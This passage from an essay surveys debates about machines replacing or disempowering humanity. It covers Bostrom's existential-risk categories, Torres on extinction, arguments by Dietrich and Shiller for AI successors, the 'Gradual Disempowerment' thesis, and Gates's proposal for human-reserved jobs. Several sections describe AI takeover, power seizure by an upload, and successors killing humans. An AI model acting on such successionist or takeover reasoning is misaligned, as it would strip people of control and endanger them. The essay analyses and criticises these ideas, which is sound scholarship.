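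Bostrom objected to the loss of play and consciousness, not the loss of *Homo sapiens* as such. If Moravec's robots kept everything we value, the farmer's starvation would be terrible but might not be part of an existential disaster. Bostrom did not apply his own wording strictly, though. One of his bangs is a superintelligence that kills everybody by turning the solar system into a giant calculator. That machine is an intelligence from Earth, so intelligence from Earth has not died out. The other half of his definition covers this case, because a giant calculator is a poor use of the solar system. Neither half clearly covers a machine that kills everybody and then uses the solar system well.

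The retired engineer, whose grandchildren live in comfort without jobs or power, might be in a crunch. Bostrom gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example of one, and Kaczynski's soft-hearted elite would run a similar society. But Huxley's society is a crunch because a stable government has stopped progress towards posthumanity. If the machines around these comfortable people went on to build a splendid civilisation, the people's lack of freedom might not be enough to make it a crunch. Bostrom leaves some room to count that lack of freedom as a catastrophe, because he says a terminal outcome can leave people alive but unable to live "the sort of life they aspire to", such as in life imprisonment or permanent enslavement. The grandchildren eat better than prisoners, but they could never govern their own city if they wanted to.

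Uploading could succeed completely by Bostrom's definition, which requires the transfer to preserve a person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. It would become a "shriek", one of his categories of existential risk, if one uploaded person grew far more intelligent than everyone else, seized power and stopped others from following. If Searle was right that running a program is not enough to produce consciousness, nobody would be conscious after the last transfer, and the things Bostrom valued would be gone.

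Joy's remedy, relinquishment, might also count as a catastrophe. Among the crunches, Bostrom lists a "misguided world government" that halts technological progress. A permanent ban on machines as capable as people might qualify, but a ban on dangerous viruses would not, because humanity could still become posthuman. Bostrom therefore had most reason to fear the broad kind of relinquishment that could have prevented replacement, although he thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

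The two men were closer on nanotechnology. Bostrom wanted temporary limits on machines that could build dangerous replicators, and supported using force against a country that refused them. He generally advised delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But he wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help with the other dangers, whereas Joy saw intelligent machines as one of the dangers.

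Bostrom (2009) later counted only three serious books on the subject, starting with Leslie's. The others were *Our Final Century* (2003) by the astronomer Martin Rees and *Catastrophe* (2004) by the American judge Richard Posner. Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. This is different from human extinction, since a civilisation can collapse and leave a billion people alive. Posner weighed the cost of preventing disasters against the lives they would take. That method suits asteroids and plagues, but under it a replacement in which nobody dies early would count as no loss.

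### Rubin's case against willing replacement

In The New Atlantis in 2003, Rubin called people who welcomed replacement "extinctionists". He cared less about how likely replacement was than about whether it would be good. To show how little we can know about that, he compared us to a distant lemur-like ancestor that could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified in our world.

Moravec could use the same example, because hardly anyone regrets that this ancestor had human descendants. The lemur's terror shows only that it is a poor judge of human life. But Rubin needs only the weaker conclusion. If we cannot tell whether the machines' world would be better than ours, we have no good reason to give up everything for it, especially since we could not undo the choice.

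Rubin also rejected the claim that evolution requires us to make way for machines, writing that "nothing in evolutionary theory suggests that we have any obligation to commit suicide". He didn't expect the machines to be morally better than people, since Kurzweil himself had estimated that they would spend about half their computing power on security.

Rubin was one of the few critics to ask whether a world in which nobody has to work would be desirable. He retells a Jewish story about a pious carter who dies, may have whatever he wants in the World to Come, and wants to go on being a carter. Machines are no threat to him if he simply loves driving a cart, because he can still do it for pleasure, but they are a threat if he wants somebody to need what he is carrying. Either motive fits the story, so both Kaczynski and the people who defend hobbies could use it to support their views.

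Rubin did not think limiting computers was promising, because they were so useful and he saw "no natural place" to stop. Instead, he wanted people to argue in defense of human love, courage and excellence. Such arguments might persuade someone about to upload out of enthusiasm, but they would not help someone losing her job.

### Extinction with and without successors

In a 2023 article for Salon, the philosopher Émile Torres named two kinds of extinction that Joy had blurred together. **Terminal extinction** is the permanent disappearance of our species, and **final extinction** is its permanent disappearance without any successors. A plague that killed everyone would cause both. If everyone uploaded their minds, *Homo sapiens* would be terminally but not finally extinct, because the uploaded people would be its successors.

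| Outcome | Class under Bostrom's scheme | Extinction in Torres's terms |
|---|---|---|
| A plague kills everyone | Bang | Terminal and final |
| A plague kills most people and the rest rebuild | Not existential | None |
| Robots price everyone out of existence | Whimper, unless the robots keep what we value | Terminal |
| Machines keep people in comfort | Crunch if progress stops, otherwise unclear | None |
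| Everyone uploads | None if uploading works | Terminal |
| Governments ban advanced machines for ever | Possibly a crunch | None |

Torres writes in another article, Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, that many people in Silicon Valley who say they want to prevent human extinction mean only the final kind. Torres thinks this misleads the public, who naturally take the phrase to mean the end of our species. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) gives the example of the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to include any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Greaves and MacAskill define the word openly, but a reader who sees only their conclusions could easily misunderstand them.

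The philosophical paper *‘Humanity’* argues that whether we should prevent extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, which depends on what we value about it. Reasoning machines may satisfy someone who values reason, but they will not satisfy someone who values the human face.

Torres also separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an **equivalence view**, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On a **further-loss view**, it is also bad because of what the world lacks afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit held a further-loss view. He thought the difference between killing 99 percent of people and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 percent, because the surviving one percent could have descendants for millions of years.

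If Joy objected only to people dying, he held something like an equivalence view and would have had no complaint about the world of 2150, in which everyone freely uploads or dies childless of old age. His discomfort about helping to build a replacement species suggests he felt some further loss. But a further-loss view need not favour our species. Torres cites estimates that 10⁵⁸ digital people could one day exist. If what is lost is happy lives, machines might supply more of them than humans could.

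Torres claims to be an equivalence theorist, "with some qualifications", and accepts that voluntary extinction without suffering would not be bad. Yet in Truthdig, Torres asks readers to oppose every form of human replacement. These positions are compatible mainly because Torres does not expect replacement to be voluntary. Torres writes that once our successors take control, "we will become both superfluous and burdensome", and that they would have good reason to kill us. Kaczynski used almost the same words to describe how an elite would see people it did not need. As in Joy's essay, most of the objection depends on the replacement going badly.

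### The case for successors

Some philosophers openly want machines to succeed us. Dietrich argues in *After The Humans Are Gone* that building intelligent machines and then bringing about our own extinction is the best thing that could happen to us and to the rest of life on Earth. Truthdig quotes Derek Shiller's argument that we should arrange our extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources.

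To illustrate Shiller's idea, suppose an island can support either a thousand people or a thousand artificial creatures whose lives would be much happier. The islanders all decide to build the creatures instead of having children. The islanders live out their lives in comfort, and the island then passes to the creatures, who enjoy it more than any human could. It is hard to identify anyone the islanders have wronged.

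But the creatures would have to accept the same argument as soon as somebody designed happier ones, so no population's claim to the island would ever be secure, however good its life was. The argument also assumes that one thing of value can always replace another. In a passage Torres quotes, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests that this is a mistake, because valuing something usually includes wanting it to last. A father who loves his daughter, for example, would not exchange her for a cleverer and happier girl.

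Joy could have used Scheffler's point, because it explains how replacement by something better could still be a loss. But the point would not justify forbidding the islanders to do as they chose.

Critics have also tried to explain why people find such ideas attractive. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, beliefs that justify humanity's replacement spread partly because they relieve people's discomfort about it. For example, losing humanity seems less tragic to someone who believes humans are cruel and irrational apes. This explanation may well be true, but it does not show that the beliefs are wrong.

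Not everyone who wants better memory or a longer life wants the species to end. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism with several other beliefs under the label "TESCREAL", but Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Truthdig concedes that many of these people are merely indifferent to whether our species survives alongside its successors. Torres thinks indifference would lead to the same result as hostility. It could if the successors wanted our land, but someone indifferent to our survival would not necessarily end it.

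### Losing influence without an attack

In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without any machine seizing power. In their view, governments, companies and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people can vote, choose what to buy and protest, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work. A ruler who orders his army to fire on a crowd has to worry that the soldiers will change sides, as the Romanian army did in 1989, whereas robot soldiers might never do so.

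As machines take over the work, institutions lose this reason to look after people, and votes alone may not be enough to replace it. The losses also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their money to influence laws, and the new laws can make workers even less necessary. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that if people permanently lost their influence in this way, it would be an existential catastrophe.

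Kulveit and his co-authors use Bostrom's term, but they are concerned with humanity's potential, while his definition covers the potential of any intelligent life from Earth. A brilliant machine civilisation in which people had no say might be acceptable under Bostrom's wording, but they would consider it a disaster. The drift into dependence that Kaczynski described, and that Joy quoted but did not pursue, would therefore count as a catastrophe for them even if nobody died.

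Kuwait, which Moravec admired for its citizens' leisure, illustrates both the attraction and the danger. A government funded by oil needs little tax from its citizens, and in May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended it for up to four years. Kuwaitis did not become poor as a result. One country proves little, and other oil producers, such as Norway, are democracies, though Norway was one before it found oil.

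One objection to the argument is that people can keep influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are politically powerful in most democracies. Kulveit's side could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that governments still need those workers. Another objection is that if machines reliably served people, every voter could have an adviser as clever as any company's, which would warn them about the drift while their votes still counted. But people can know what is causing a problem, as drivers in a traffic jam do, and still be unable to solve it.

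People could also disagree about whether a permanent loss of influence would be a catastrophe if everyone lived well. Many people now never think about how little influence they have as one voter among a hundred million. Together, though, those voters can still remove a government, and in this future they could not. Someone who thinks government exists only to make people comfortable may not mind the loss. Kaczynski would have minded very much, and Joy's complaint that people had "no control" suggests that he would have too.

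### Jobs that only people may do

The most prominent recent warning about people being unneeded came from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates in an August 2026 essay. According to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be 'Worst Source of Injustice'*, Gates wrote that there was "no plan to ease the entry into the AI era". Three years earlier, he had expected the disruption to be bumpy but manageable. He told Semafor that he was shocked to be "sort of the first one" to call the situation crazy. Joy had also complained in 2000 that there was no plan, though he worried mostly about people dying.

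Gates also warned about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but his most unusual proposal is that governments declare certain jobs "human reserved", so that employers could not give them to machines. One of his examples is a worker on $20 an hour who loses her job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. Over a year of 2,000 hours, employing her would cost $40,000, which is $20,000 more than the robot. But if the robot took the job and the government paid her old wage while she stayed at home, the total cost would be $60,000. Reserving the job is therefore the cheaper way to protect her income, if one ignores the value of her free time.

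A law reserving a cashier's job for people would protect her income, but it is less certain to make her feel needed. She would know that a machine could do the job for half the price and that only the law prevented it. Kaczynski would probably have called such work a surrogate activity, or grouped it with the shoe-shining he found contemptible. Reserving some other jobs would also protect everyone's influence. If only people could be judges, army officers or safety inspectors, important decisions would still require human consent.

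Gates admits that someone would have to decide which jobs to reserve, and that some countries might allow more automation than others. He therefore wants global coordination that includes China. The taxes Moravec and Bostrom proposed had the same problem.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was more optimistic. International Business Times quotes him as saying in June that AI would displace some jobs and create others, because "when technology increases supply, human ambition often generates more demand". He is right about earlier technologies. But more demand for legal advice creates jobs for lawyers only if people want human lawyers or machines cannot supply the advice more cheaply.

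### Rereading Joy, and his date of 2030

In 2024 the economics writer James Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, described Joy's essay as perhaps the symbolic point at which American optimism about technology ended. He did not find the essay prescient, writing that Joy's nanomachines were still science fiction and that gene editing seemed "more promising than scary". But he allowed that AI had recently become powerful enough for a serious debate about whether the future would need us, "at least as workers". The passages by Kaczynski and Moravec that Joy began with are mostly about that possibility.

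Pethokoukis also suggests that the essay may have done what Joy wanted. The United States started a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 but never pursued the self-assembling machines Drexler had described, and Pethokoukis thinks fears like Joy's could be one reason. His only evidence is the sequence of events. Leading chemists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued that such machines could not work, which would have discouraged officials anyway.

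It is too early to fully judge Joy's forecast that intelligent robots would be possible by 2030, but part of it has held up well. He expected computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000, when a personal computer could perform roughly a billion operations a second. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about a million billion. The comparison is somewhat generous to the forecast, because the chip costs as much as a car and reaches that speed only with rather imprecise arithmetic, but computers still reached the power he expected several years early.

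Joy has also been right so far that this much computing power would be enough for machines that seem intelligent, although researchers needed new methods too. Programs running on such chips now solve difficult mathematical problems. Pethokoukis wrote before much of this progress, so his judgement that serious debate had only just become worthwhile is out of date.

Robots have advanced more slowly than AI software. They weld cars and carry shelves around warehouses, but one that could cook in a stranger's kitchen, mend the sink and look after the children would still be remarkable. Joy wrote that it was only "a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself. This looks like the weakest part of his forecast. Anyone who has the files can copy an AI program in minutes, but people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories that it depends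 on.

People could become unneeded long before robots can reproduce, though. Gates's other example of job loss is an accounting worker replaced by a program, which does not need a body.
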